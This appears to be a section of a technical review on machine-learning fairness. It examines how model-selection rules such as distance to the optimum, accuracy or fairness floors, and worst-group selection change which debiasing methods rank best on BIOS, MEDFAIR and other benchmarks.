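Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, define a fictitious world in which protected attributes such as race and gender have no causal effect on the outcome, directly or indirectly. Base rates there are the same in every group, so demographic parity and equalized odds no longer conflict with each other or with accuracy. Making a real-world model fairer can then make it more accurate about that world. Nobody can observe such a world, so they approximate it by adjusting the data before training. In simulations and on US mortgage data, this approach achieved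 fairness without a loss of predictive performance.

Zhao and Gordon's theorem holds for any labels, including perfectly correct ones, so demographic parity costs accuracy if the true base rates differ. Leininger and colleagues avoid this conclusion by assuming that the differences come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection. Even if they do, the effects of discrimination may be real. If past discrimination has left group B with lower incomes, a bank that lends as though it hadn't will see more defaults. One can argue on moral grounds that the bank should accept those losses, but the person making that argument still accepts that the cost exists.

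Much of the dispute is therefore about which outcomes accuracy should be measured against. The argument from biased labels is strong where the labels are human judgements, as with the guesses about students. It is much weaker for BIOS, where the labels are the job titles in people's own biographies. Most nurses in the data really are women, whatever the reasons, so the accuracy lost to demographic parity there is not a measurement error. Equal opportunity need not reduce accuracy on BIOS, since a classifier that recognized every profession perfectly would also satisfy it.

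Better data is therefore an attractive remedy, and the property tax results suggest it can work. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that collecting more features may be impossible in practice, and that researchers who present it as a value-neutral solution overlook its moral assumptions.

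## Do different selection rules pick different winners?

To give each method one row in a table, researchers have to pick one model from the dozens that the method produces. In *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues found five kinds of selection rule in earlier papers:

- Minimum loss takes the model with the lowest value of the error function that training minimizes, as in *Fairness without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto and colleagues, 2018) and *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations* (Li, Baldwin and Cohn, 2018), the source of ADV.
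- Maximum utility takes the model with the best overall performance, such as the highest accuracy, as in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti and colleagues, 2020).
- With selection by eye, researchers plot fairness against accuracy and choose a point that looks like a good compromise, as in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) and the paper that introduced INLP.
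- Constrained selection takes the best model on one measure among those that pass a threshold on the other, as in the paper that introduced DADV and *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* (Subramanian and colleagues, 2021).
- Minimum distance to the optimum (DTO) takes the model whose scores lie closest to an ideal point with the best value on both measures, as in the paper that introduced A-ADV and *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022).

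By this account, the papers behind ADV, INLP, DADV and A-ADV used four different selection rules, so comparing their published scores means comparing the rules as well as the methods. Shen and colleagues reimplemented ADV, DADV, FairBatch and INLP and got better results than the original papers for all four, which they attributed to better tuning and model selection.

DTO comes from general work on problems with several objectives, where Salukvadze described the idea in 1971. Han and colleagues brought it into fairness research in 2021 to compare methods, and in 2022 Han and colleagues proposed also using it to pick models and decide when to stop training.

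The five kinds of selection rule above don't cover every paper. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) lists the selection rules used in 17 papers on fairness methods and benchmarks. Five of the papers state no rule. Three choose the model that performs best on its worst-off group, a rule that is not among the five kinds. One reports the best test result for each measure separately, so its accuracy and fairness figures may come from different models.

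### Four methods and seven rules

Han and colleagues tested how much the selection rule matters on the four-group version of BIOS. They compared INLP, ADV, DADV and A-ADV using only models that Shen and colleagues had already published, so every rule had the same models to choose from.

They applied seven rules to the development set. Three picked the model with the smallest DTO, the highest accuracy and the highest fairness, respectively. The other four set a floor relative to the standard model, whose accuracy was about 82% and fairness about 58%. Two of these required 5 or 10 points more fairness, which gave floors of 63% and 68%, and picked the most accurate model above the floor. The other two allowed 5 or 10 points less accuracy, which gave floors of 77% and 72%, and picked the fairest model above the floor.

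This produced 28 picks, one for each method under each rule. Han and colleagues judged all of them by their DTO on the test set, with 100% on both measures as the ideal point:

DTO = √((100 − accuracy)² + (100 − fairness)²)

For example, the A-ADV model with the smallest DTO on the development set had a test accuracy of 69.73% and a fairness of 78.82%, so its test DTO is √(30.27² + 21.18²) = 36.9. In the table, smaller is better and bold marks the winner of each row.

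| Rule applied to the development set | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest DTO | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** |
| Highest accuracy | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest accuracy with fairness of at least 63% | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | **39.5** |
| Highest accuracy with fairness of at least 68% | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | **39.0** |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 |
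| Highest fairness with accuracy of at least 77% | 41.9 | 41.2 | **40.4** | 43.8 |
| Highest fairness with accuracy of at least 72% | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 |

Every method wins at least one row. A-ADV comes first in three rows and last in three others. DADV wins only two rows, but it is first or second in six of the seven and never last. Han and colleagues conclude that the choice of selection rule can bias any judgment of which method is best. They propose scoring the whole trade-off curve instead, which a later section examines.

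A method's rank can change even when its selected model doesn't. INLP's four scores of 41.9 all come from the same model. It ranks first when the other methods are represented by their most accurate models, third under both accuracy floors, and last when every method is represented by its model with the smallest DTO. ADV also moves from second to first with the same model when the accuracy floor drops from 77% to 72%. The lower floor changes DADV's selected model to one that is about six points less accurate and two points fairer, which is further from the ideal point.

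### Which wins are solid?

Some of the margins are small. A-ADV wins the first row by 1.0 points, DADV wins the second-to-last by 0.8, and ADV wins the last by 0.7. The largest margin is DADV's 9.5-point lead over ADV under highest fairness, but even this is less than one and a half standard errors, because ADV's accuracy in that row had a standard deviation of 16.5 points across runs.

The evidence that DADV and A-ADV swap places is weak, because a swap requires each method to clearly beat the other under some rule. DADV clearly beats A-ADV under highest fairness, by 22 points or about five standard errors. It also leads by 3.4 points, about two and a half standard errors, under the 77% accuracy floor. A-ADV's three leads over DADV are only 1.0 to 1.6 points, each about half a standard error or less. These estimates assume that accuracy and fairness vary independently between runs. If runs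 that lose accuracy tend to gain fairness, DTO varies less and A-ADV's leads are larger relative to their standard errors, but the published averages and standard deviations don't show whether this happens.

INLP's reversals are much larger. It beats A-ADV by 3.5 points under highest accuracy and loses to it by more than 13 under both fairness floors. However, Han and colleagues report a standard deviation of zero for INLP, probably because Shen and colleagues had run it only once. They ran it once because its results for a given number of rounds depend heavily on the random seed. These figures therefore don't show how often INLP would win under highest accuracy if the experiment were repeated.

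Another reason to doubt that win is that the winning INLP model, discussed in the first section, gained eight points of fairness between the development set and the test set, while the other three methods' picks in that row gained just over four. On the development set, ADV had the smallest DTO in that row, and INLP didn't win any row. The claim that every method wins at least once therefore holds on the test set but not on the development set, for the same 28 models.

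### Picking by one rule and judging by another

The table scores every pick by DTO, whatever rule chose it, so six of its seven rows select on one criterion and score on another. Each row could instead be judged by what its rule is meant to maximize, which is accuracy in three rows and fairness in three. Doing this with the full results from Han and colleagues changes the winner in four of the seven rows.

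| Rule applied to the development set | Winner by test DTO | Winner by development DTO | Winner on the rule's own measure (test set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest DTO | A-ADV | A-ADV | A-ADV |
| Highest accuracy | INLP | ADV | ADV |
| Highest accuracy, fairness at least 63% | A-ADV | DADV | DADV |
| Highest accuracy, fairness at least 68% | A-ADV | A-ADV | A-ADV |
| Highest fairness | DADV | DADV | INLP |
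| Highest fairness, accuracy at least 77% | DADV | ADV | DADV |
| Highest fairness, accuracy at least 72% | ADV | A-ADV | DADV |

Someone who sets a fairness floor of 63% presumably wants the most accurate model that meets it. That model is DADV's, which is three points more accurate than A-ADV's. A-ADV wins on DTO because its model exceeds the floor and DTO counts the extra fairness.

Judging by the rule's own measure also has a weakness. INLP wins the highest-fairness row with the model described earlier, which is perfectly fair but only 29.8% accurate. DTO ranks that model last. Each method still wins at least one row on the rules' own measures, but ADV's only win is by 0.03 points of accuracy.

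The experiment also has limited coverage. Four of its seven rules are versions of constrained selection, and it tests neither minimum loss nor selection by eye. It uses one dataset, and three of its four methods are closely related. The results also omit the standard model, which has an accuracy of about 82% and a fairness of about 58%. Its DTO would be roughly 46, which is better than five of the 28 picks. Under the highest-fairness rule, three of the four methods would have a worse DTO than this model, which has no debiasing.

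The experiment shows that the same trained models can be ranked in several ways, depending on the selection rule. A comparison is therefore unreliable if the rule is unstated or differs between methods. The experiment provides much weaker evidence about which method suits which rule.

### Tests on other data

At about the same time, Zong and colleagues tried three selection rules on the standard model across ten medical imaging datasets, including chest X-rays, skin photographs and brain scans. The first rule picked the model with the best overall performance. The second picked the model with the highest AUC for its worst-off group, among models where no group could do better without another doing worse. The third used DTO, with each group's AUC as one of the measures.

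Choosing models by the worst-off group's performance gave that group a significantly higher AUC on the test data than choosing by overall performance. The two rules' average ranks were about 1.5 and 2.5 out of three, respectively. This improvement is expected, because a rule tends to do well on the measure it selects for. Overall AUC was not significantly lower, so the improvement seems to have come with little loss in overall performance.

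Zong and colleagues then used the worst-group rule to compare the standard model with ten other methods. None was significantly better than the standard model on worst-group AUC, overall AUC or the gap between groups. So changing how they picked a standard model had a more reliable effect than replacing it with a debiasing method. But they compared the methods under only one rule, so their results don't show whether another rule would have changed the ranking.

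Tan and colleagues test this more directly. On their seven image datasets, they used two rules to select models from three methods: the standard model, RandAugment, and GroupDRO, which trains a model to reduce its loss on the worst-off group. One rule chose the model with the best overall performance.

The other selection rule took fairness into account. It started with a standard model chosen by DTO. For RandAugment and GroupDRO, it then considered the models that did better than the standard model for both groups, and selected the one with the smallest gap between the groups. If there were none, it selected the model with the smallest gap among those that did better for the disadvantaged group but worse for the advantaged one. If there were none of those either, it selected the model closest to the standard one.

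The method with the smallest gap changed on six of the seven datasets. On Fitz17k, a set of skin images grouped by skin type, GroupDRO went from the largest gap of the three (3.55 points) to the smallest (1.92). On UTKFace, a set of face photographs, it went from the smallest (2.18) to the largest (2.44). Many of these differences are well within the noise. Over five runs, the standard model's gap had a standard deviation of 0.64 on UTKFace and 2.08 on HAM10000, another set of skin images.

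By contrast, the selection rule didn't change which method performed best. Under both rules, RandAugment had the highest overall accuracy or AUC on all seven datasets and, apart from one tie, the best score for the worst-off group. So these results support Han and colleagues when methods are ranked by the size of their gap, but a researcher who cared about overall or worst-group performance would have chosen RandAugment either way.

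Tan and colleagues also checked whether the picks had the same effect on new data. They sorted each pick by whether it helped both groups, helped one at the other's expense or harmed both, first on the development set and then on the test set. RandAugment's picks stayed in the same category on all seven datasets, while those of the other twelve methods in the full comparison did so on only two to five. A rule that protects both groups on the development set may therefore fail to do so on the test set, much as INLP's fairness changed in the BIOS experiment.

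*FairGridSearch* (Ma, 2024) found on three tabular datasets that the choice of accuracy and fairness measures also matters when comparing models. The effects of classifier type and decision threshold were inconsistent across the datasets.

*Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) gives a reason why winners may change so easily. It compares seven debiasing methods after a search over many settings and random seeds, keeping only the models on each method's frontier. Several methods offered competitive trade-offs on almost every dataset, and all seven did on the German credit data. When methods can reach nearly the same combinations of accuracy and fairness, the selection rule mostly determines where along their frontiers they are compared, and a small difference there is enough to change the winner. The close results for DADV and A-ADV fit this explanation, but INLP's losses of more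 than 13 points under the fairness floors don't, because its best model at that level of fairness was far less accurate than its rivals'.

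## What happens when loss or accuracy alone picks the model?

In ordinary machine learning, developers keep the model with the lowest loss or the highest accuracy on the development set. Both measure average performance, so a large group counts for more than a small one. If 90% of the people in the data belong to one group, a gain of one point in that group's accuracy cancels out a loss of nine points in the other's. Tan and colleagues warn that selecting models this way often favours the majority and disadvantages minorities.

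### Why loss and accuracy can disagree

A classifier usually gives each class a probability and answers with the most probable one. Accuracy depends only on the answer. The most common loss, cross-entropy, depends on the probability p that the classifier gave to the correct class:

loss = −ln p

The loss is 0.11 when p, the probability a model gives to the correct label, is 0.9. It is 0.92 when p is 0.4 and 6.9 when p is 0.001, so a confident mistake adds far more loss than a narrow one. Suppose two models each sort ten loan applications into good and bad. Model A gets nine right with p = 0.9 and one wrong with p = 0.001. Model B gets eight right with p = 0.7 and two wrong with p = 0.4. Model A is more accurate, but its average loss is 0.79, against 0.47 for model B. Loss and accuracy often favor different models late in training, when a network grows more confident and its remaining mistakes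 add more loss.

With a debiasing method, "loss" can also mean two things. It may be the classification error alone, in which case fairness plays no part in the choice. Or it may be the whole training objective, including the fairness term. The whole objective is a reasonable guide to when to stop a single training run, but it can't compare runs with different trade-off settings. For a method that penalizes gaps,

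error + λ × gap ≥ error,

so raising λ can only add to the objective unless debiasing also lowers the classification error. Minimum loss then favours λ = 0, the standard model. Adversarial training has the opposite problem because its objective subtracts λ times the adversary's error. An adversary reduced to guessing between two equally common groups has a cross-entropy of 0.69. If the classification error is 0.60 at λ = 0 and 1.00 at λ = 10, the objective falls from 0.60 to −5.9, and minimum loss picks the much worse classifier. A paper that selects by minimum loss therefore needs to state which loss it means.

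### Accuracy alone tends to switch debiasing off

A trade-off setting of zero gives the standard model, so when improving fairness lowers accuracy, the most accurate candidate is usually the least debiased one. In the BIOS experiment by Han and colleagues, selecting by accuracy alone gave all four methods an accuracy of 81.3% to 81.5% and a fairness of only 58.6 to 62.4, close to the standard model's 82% and 58.

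INLP scored 62.4, but on the development set all four methods had a fairness between 54.4 and 55.2. The rule had in effect picked four models nearly identical to the standard one, so ranking them reveals little about the methods. With DTO as the selection rule, the three adversarial methods had a fairness of 78.8 to 83.7 but lost 12 to 17 points of accuracy.

Accuracy-only selection keeps the debiasing where debiasing raises accuracy, as it does on MOJI if the development set is balanced like the test set.

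### Fairness alone can pick a useless model

Selecting by fairness alone fails worse. It picks INLP's perfectly fair model, which at 29.8% is about as accurate as labelling everyone a professor (29.9%). Any other classifier that ignores its input, such as one that answers at random, also treats every group alike and so satisfies equal opportunity, equalized odds and demographic parity.

A classifier can gain fairness this way without becoming wholly useless. Take the standard model and, for a randomly chosen share q of people, replace its answer with "professor". In every group, the true positive rate for each other occupation shrinks by the factor 1 − q, so the gaps shrink by the same factor. So does the gap for professors, since the replacement adds the same amount to each group's rate. Apart from sampling noise,

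new fairness = 100 − (1 − q) × (100 − old fairness)

new accuracy = (1 − q) × old accuracy + q × 29.9

Replacing half of the standard model's predictions at random (q = 0.5) raises its fairness from 58 to 79 and lowers its accuracy from 82% to about 56%, but serves no group better. Random replacement is a useful baseline because a debiasing method ought to be more accurate at the same level of fairness.

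| Method, picked by fairness alone | Fairness | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy of random replacement at the same fairness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 100.0 | 29.8 | 30 |
| A-ADV | 99.0 | 37.9 | 31 |
| ADV | 90.2 | 51.6 | 42 |
| DADV | 88.6 | 61.8 | 44 |

DADV's model is well above the baseline, but INLP's is no better than it. INLP does even worse under the two fairness floors from the previous section, where the model selected for it had a fairness of 75.0 and an accuracy of 53.8%. Random replacement would reach about 61% accuracy at that fairness.

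A method's result under this rule depends partly on the strongest setting researchers tried. DADV's 61.8% may mean only that none of its settings was extreme enough to make it collapse. ADV's accuracy varied so much between seeds that some of its runs probably collapsed while others did not.

### Picking by the worst-off group

A useless classifier can't rank first if fairness means the score of the worst-off group, because it performs badly for every group. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) built a selection criterion on this idea in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*. They treat each group's error as a separate quantity to minimize, so a model is on their frontier if no other model does at least as well for every group and better for at least one. They then choose the model on the frontier with the lowest error for its worst-off group.

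When researchers apply the rule to a list of trained models, the frontier condition only breaks ties. The winner already has the best worst-group score, so only a model with the same score could dominate it. If two models are both 70% accurate for group B, but one is 80% accurate for group A and the other is 90% accurate, the condition rules out the model with 80%.

Martinez and colleagues prove that any classifier with equal errors in all groups is at least as bad for every group as the one their criterion picks. If that model still has a gap between groups, closing it means levelling down, which raises some groups' errors without lowering any other group's. They leave that decision to policymakers. With two groups and an unbroken frontier, choosing the smallest gap and choosing the lowest worst-group error lead to the same model. With three groups, the two rules may pick different models.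 Suppose one model has error rates of 10%, 25% and 30%, and another has 18%, 17% and 32%. Neither dominates the other. The second has the smaller gap between its best and worst groups (15 points against 20), but the first has the lower worst-group error (30% against 32%).

### The MEDFAIR experiments

Zong and colleagues tested this rule in MEDFAIR (released in 2022, published in 2023), the medical imaging study from the previous section. They trained over 7,000 models, using eleven algorithms on ten datasets ranging from a few hundred scans to 370,955 chest X-rays. The algorithms were the standard model, resampling, a network with separate output layers for each group, three adversarial methods, two that try to separate group information from medical information, and three designed to make models robust to unfamiliar data. They ran a search of 20 runs for each algorithm on every combination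 of dataset and protected attribute (age, sex, race or skin type).

To find out whether anything was better in general, and not just on one dataset, they used ranks. On each of 18 combinations of dataset and attribute, the best performer gets rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on. The Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ more than they would by chance if all the competitors were equally good. If they do, the Nemenyi test gives the smallest difference between two average ranks that counts as significant:

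critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

Here k is the number of competitors, N is the number of combinations, and q is a constant that grows with k. For three selection rules and 18 combinations, the critical difference at the usual 5% level is 0.78.

Zong and colleagues first applied their three rules to the standard model alone. The table shows the average ranks on the test data, where lower is better.

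| Selection rule | Worst-group AUC | Overall AUC | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall performance | 2.53 | 1.56 | 2.29 |
| Smallest DTO | 1.93 | 2.19 | 2.05 |
| Best worst-group score on the frontier | 1.49 | 2.29 | 1.65 |

On worst-group AUC, the worst-group rule ranked significantly better than selection by overall performance, by 1.04 ranks. On overall AUC it ranked 0.73 worse, just short of a significant difference, so the finding of "no significant loss" held only narrowly.

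Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. Averaged over the 18 combinations, the worst-group rule raised worst-group AUC by about 1.1 points and lowered overall AUC by about 0.5. On the six chest X-ray combinations, each with more than 200,000 images, the gain in worst-group AUC was always under 0.6 points. The biggest changes came from datasets with a few hundred scans, where worst-group AUC rose by 8.0 points on lung scans grouped by age and fell by 6.8 on retinal scans grouped by age. With so few test scans, either change could be luck. But the rules may differ more than these results show, because Zong and colleagues stopped training whenever worst-group AUC failed to improve for five epochs, whichever rule chose among the models afterwards.

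As the previous section described, none of the eleven algorithms significantly beat the standard model under the worst-group rule. The result was the same when the models were trained on one hospital's data and tested on another's.

This test was hard to pass because, with eleven competitors, the critical difference rises to about 3.6 ranks. The standard model's average rank on worst-group AUC was 5.1, so a method needed an average of about 1.6 to beat it significantly, which means coming first or second in almost every combination. SWAD came closest, at 2.8, and had a higher worst-group AUC than the standard model in 14 of the 18 combinations. It may well help, but it isn't a debiasing method in the usual sense, because it averages the network's weights over many training steps and never uses group labels. LAFTR ranked best among the algorithms that do use them, at 4.6, barely ahead of the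 standard model.

Zong and colleagues suggest matching the measure to the decision. For diagnosis, they favour the worst-off group's score, because diagnosing one patient correctly does not deprive another. For scarce resources such as intensive-care beds, they consider the gap between groups more relevant.

### What later studies found

Several later benchmarks have produced results similar to MEDFAIR's. In *FairMedFM*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2024) evaluated 20 large pretrained models on 17 medical imaging datasets and found that existing debiasing methods had limited effect when they adjusted only a small part of each model. Tan and colleagues found that many debiasing methods don't reliably beat a well-tuned standard model on other kinds of images. In *Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026), six strategies did not differ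 significantly in how much AUC varied between groups (p = 0.32), but they did differ on worst-group AUC, where one of the debiasing strategies scored lowest.

One exception is FairDi, which Masroor, Hassan and colleagues (2024) evaluated in *Fair Distillation* using the same rank tests on five of the MEDFAIR datasets. FairDi trains a specialist model for each group, then trains one model to imitate the specialist for each patient's group. Its average rank on worst-group AUC was 1.36 out of five, compared with 3.91 for the standard model. The critical difference for five methods and eleven combinations is 1.84, so FairDi's lead over the standard model is significant. Masroor and colleagues report that FairDi was significantly better than all its rivals, but by this formula its lead of 1.28 over SWAD is too small to be significant.

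Part of FairDi's gain comes from a different loss function and CutMix, which pastes parts of one training image into another. On HAM10000 with sex as the attribute, these two changes raised the standard model's worst-group AUC from 0.883 to 0.928. Training on the specialists' predictions then raised it to 0.955.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, are more positive about debiasing on data from the same source. They trained 3,456 models on one chest X-ray collection. When the task was to detect an enlarged heart, the standard model's rate of missed cases differed by 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Several debiasing methods closed this gap at a similar overall AUC. They measured error rates after applying a decision threshold to the models' scores. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so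 a method can improve their measure without changing Zong and colleagues' results. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) also targets error rates. It reports that its method had the most equal rates of those compared and lost only 0.006 and 0.007 AUC on two datasets, while one rival lost 0.061.

### When selecting by accuracy alone makes sense

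Selecting on accuracy alone suits a user who will accept no loss of accuracy. Any fairness that a debiasing method adds under this rule comes without such a loss, and if the method adds none, it is of no use to that user.

Another argument for selecting on accuracy is that performance carries over to new settings better than fairness does. When Yang and colleagues tested their chest X-ray models on data from other hospitals, models with a high AUC on the original data also tended to have a high AUC there. Fairness was less predictable, and across 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, the correlation between fairness on the original data and fairness elsewhere was as high as 0.98 but negative in five. In those five, choosing the fairest model on the original data would tend to give the new hospital a less fair one. But developers can also select models whose internal representations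 reveal less about patients' demographics, which they can measure on their own data. Such models were often the fairest at other hospitals.

The most common reason for ignoring fairness is that the development data has no group labels, so nobody can calculate a gap or a worst-group score. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Change is Hard*, a benchmark of 20 algorithms and 12 datasets, that overall accuracy is a poor choice even then. On six of the datasets, they used various rules that need no group labels to decide when to stop training, and compared the resulting worst-group accuracy with that of an ideal rule that always picks the best stopping point for the worst-off group. Each group combines an attribute with a class, such as women with a healthy X-ray.

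| Rule for stopping | Average loss of worst-group accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 1.8 |
| Highest accuracy averaged equally over classes | 2.7 |
| Highest overall AUC | 8.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy is the accuracy on the class the model classifies least accurately, and computing it requires only the ordinary class labels. On CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset in which about 10% of images show no disease, selecting the model by worst-class accuracy lost 0.4 points, while selecting it by overall accuracy lost 30.9. A model can do poorly on a class that rare and still classify most images correctly.

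The rule works less well when the unfairness lies within a class. A class's accuracy is an average over its groups, so accuracy can be much lower for the worst group than for the worst class. On CelebA, the celebrity photographs, selecting by worst-class accuracy still lost 5.0 points. Yang and colleagues also found that, on several datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower precision on their worst class, meaning that a larger share of the cases they assigned to that class didn't belong there.

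## How do selection by eye and selection by threshold work?

Selecting for accuracy alone tends to produce a model with little debiasing, and selecting for fairness alone can produce a useless one, so many researchers look for a compromise. The simplest way is to plot the candidate models and choose one by eye, as Elazar and Goldberg did with adversarial training and Ravfogel and colleagues did with INLP.

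In the plot for INLP, fairness rises and accuracy falls over the projection rounds. A natural place to stop is a bend in the curve, after which further gains in fairness come with a much larger loss of accuracy.

A curve can have more than one bend, though. In the four-group BIOS experiment by Han and colleagues, moving from DADV's most accurate setting to one with 80.4% accuracy lowers accuracy by one point and raises fairness by about five. Lowering accuracy by another six points, to 74.2%, raises fairness by only about two, so 80.4% looks like the place to stop. But a further six-point drop, to 68.1%, raises fairness from 67.0 to 79.5, so another researcher could reasonably stop there instead.

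How steep a curve looks also depends on the scales of the axes. DADV's fairest setting has an accuracy of 61.8% and a fairness of 88.6. A line from the setting with 68.1% accuracy to this one rises at about 55 degrees when accuracy is on the horizontal axis and both axes have the same scale. If a square plot shows accuracy from 60% to 82% and fairness from 0 to 100, the same line rises at only 18 degrees, and the gain in fairness looks small compared with the loss in accuracy.

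Nobody else can reproduce a choice made by eye, because there is no stated rule to apply to a new dataset or another set of runs. The researcher's hopes can also influence the choice. The curves for A-ADV and DADV seem to cross, so a researcher who picks both models near 80% accuracy will report that DADV is better, and one who picks them near 70% will favor A-ADV.

Still, a plot shows things that a formula can miss, such as a collapsed model with near-perfect fairness, a wide gap between one usable setting and the next, or an excellent model that narrowly fails a threshold. If researchers publish the whole plot, readers with other priorities can make their own choice.

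### Sorting 200 models into five types

Choosing by eye gets harder with hundreds of candidates, and a plot of two scores doesn't show how each model reaches its decisions. *Visual Model Selection using Feature Importance Clusters in Fairness-Performance Similarity Optimized Space* (Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues, 2025) proposes an interactive tool that sorts the candidates into a few types. The tool was tested on 200 decision-tree models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. All 200 came from one debiasing method with different trade-off settings.

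The tool describes each model by its AUC, its fairness and a list of how heavily it relies on each input feature. The user sets how close two models' scores must be to count as similar (0.05 in this test) and how far apart they must be to count as dissimilar (0.2). From the similar and dissimilar pairs, the tool learns a measure of distance between feature lists that puts similar models close together and dissimilar ones far apart, then groups the models by that distance. Kitharidis and colleagues tried between 3 and 20 groups and chose five by combining four standard measures of how well separated the groups are. Used alone, two of the four measures would each have given three groups.

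The fairness score here is a version of demographic parity, taken for whichever of race, gender and age comes out worst. Higher is fairer.

| Number of models | Average AUC | Average fairness | What the models rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0.549 | 0.962 | Almost nothing; nearly the same answer for everyone |
| 36 | 0.765 | 0.798 | Mainly education and capital gains |
| 36 | 0.889 | 0.461 | Mainly marital and family status |
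| 15 | 0.894 | 0.338 | Mainly marital and family status, with more variety between models |
| 54 | 0.896 | 0.195 | Marital and family status and capital gains, plus gender and age |

Moving from the bottom row to the middle one raises fairness by 0.27 and lowers AUC by only 0.007. The next step up the table raises fairness by 0.34 and lowers AUC by 0.124, which is about 13 times as much AUC lost per point of fairness. Few users would choose the bottom row after seeing these numbers. A lender or employer may also avoid it because its model uses gender and age directly, as the last column shows.

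However, all 200 models come from varying the trade-off setting of one method, so the five groups are roughly consecutive sections of a single curve. The user still has to choose a section by eye. Kitharidis and colleagues have not yet tested the tool with the auditors, policymakers and other experts it is meant for.

### Two directions for a threshold

Constrained selection replaces the eye with a rule that anyone can repeat. It comes in two directions:

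- with an accuracy floor, pick the fairest model whose accuracy is at least a;
- with a fairness floor, pick the most accurate model whose fairness is at least f.

The floor only separates acceptable models from unacceptable ones. With a fairness floor of 90, a model that scores 89.9 is rejected however accurate it is, and a model that scores 99 gets no credit for the extra nine points. This makes sense if the floor reflects a real requirement, such as the lowest accuracy at which a hospital would use a diagnostic tool, but less sense if a researcher picked a round number.

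Shen and colleagues compare the same trained INLP and FairSCL models under a minimum accuracy and then under a minimum fairness, using approximate scores from a plot for the gender-only version of BIOS. When accuracy must be at least 0.70, INLP does better, with a fairness of about 0.95 compared with about 0.89 for FairSCL. When fairness must be at least 0.96, FairSCL does better, with an accuracy of about 0.53 compared with about 0.49 for INLP.

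The winner changes because the two floors compare the methods at different parts of their curves. INLP has a model with a fairness of about 0.95 and an accuracy of at least 0.70, but its accuracy drops by more than 20 points when it reaches a fairness of 0.96. If the fairness floor were 0.94, INLP would win in that direction too, because no FairSCL model that fair reaches 70% accuracy. When one method's curve lies above the other's everywhere, that method wins in both directions at any floor it can meet.

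FairSCL's win also comes at a fairness level where neither method is much use. Randomly replacing the standard model's answers with "professor" until its fairness reached 0.96 would leave its accuracy at about 44%, not far below INLP's 49% and FairSCL's 53%. Comparing the methods at such a high fairness threshold mostly shows which one loses accuracy more slowly as fairness increases.

Researchers may also apply a selection rule twice, once to choose an epoch from each training run and again to choose among the runs. Shen and colleagues' software allows either DTO or constrained selection for choosing the epoch. Researchers who use DTO at that stage and a threshold at the next could discard the epoch that the threshold would have selected, so a paper should state the rule for both stages.

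### Floors on BIOS

Floors set 5 or 10 points from the standard model's scores, like those of Han and colleagues, are easy to apply to other datasets, but they depend on how well the researchers tuned that model. If it had been 79% accurate instead of 82%, a 5-point allowance would have put the accuracy floor at 74% instead of 77%.

A fairness floor penalizes a method with few usable settings. INLP's most accurate model has a test accuracy of 81.4%, but its fairness on the development set is 54.4, below the 63 that the 5-point floor requires. The most accurate INLP model above the floor has a test accuracy of only 53.8%. Its development fairness is more than 11 points above the floor, at 74.4, compared with 3 to 4.4 points above for the other three methods. Raising the floor to 68 still selects the same INLP model. A different random seed might have produced an INLP model between these two.

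The two accuracy floors show a different effect. These are the test scores of the fairest models above each floor:

| Method | Accuracy, 77% floor | Fairness, 77% floor | Accuracy, 72% floor | Fairness, 72% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 81.4 | 62.4 | 81.4 | 62.4 |
| ADV | 79.1 | 64.5 | 79.1 | 64.5 |
| DADV | 80.4 | about 65 | 74.2 | 67.0 |
| A-ADV | 79.9 | about 61 | 74.9 | 65.4 |

With the lower floor, DADV has the highest fairness of the four, which is what the rule selects for. But it loses first place on DTO to ADV, because DTO also counts the accuracy DADV gave up. The lower floor allowed five more points of accuracy loss, and DADV gave up those points for more fairness, while ADV had no fairer model in the new range.

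DADV's choice looked much better on the development set, where giving up 6.2 points of accuracy raised its fairness from 57.4 to 64.2. On the test set, the same loss of accuracy raised fairness by only about two points. The lower floor improved DADV's development DTO from 47.1 to 44.4 but worsened its test DTO from 40.4 to 41.9.

### Passing on development data and failing on test data

A model can meet a threshold on the development set by luck. Suppose a firm requires two groups' true positive rates to be within 5 points of each other, and a model's real rates are 80% and 73%. If the development set has 100 qualified people from each group, the standard error of the measured gap is

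√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.73 × 0.27 / 100) ≈ 0.06,

or 6 points. The model then passes about a third of the time, although its real gap is 7 points. With 2,500 people from each group, it passes about 5% of the time.

Constrained selection makes this problem worse. When improving fairness lowers accuracy, the most accurate model that passes a fairness floor usually scores just above it, so a small chance drop in fairness on new data is enough to make it fail. Searching through many candidates also makes it more likely that some pass by luck. A firm that must meet the requirement on new data can set a stricter floor on the development set, but this will reject some models that would have met the requirement.

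All of Han and colleagues' constrained picks met their floors on the test set on average. The floors were easier to meet there because all 28 picks had higher fairness on the test set than on the development set. One likely reason is that the development set is less than half as large, and random error in small groups' rates tends to widen the measured gaps. A floor of 90 would have ruled out every candidate, including the INLP model that scored 100.0 on the test set, because no method's average fairness exceeded 86.6 on the development set.

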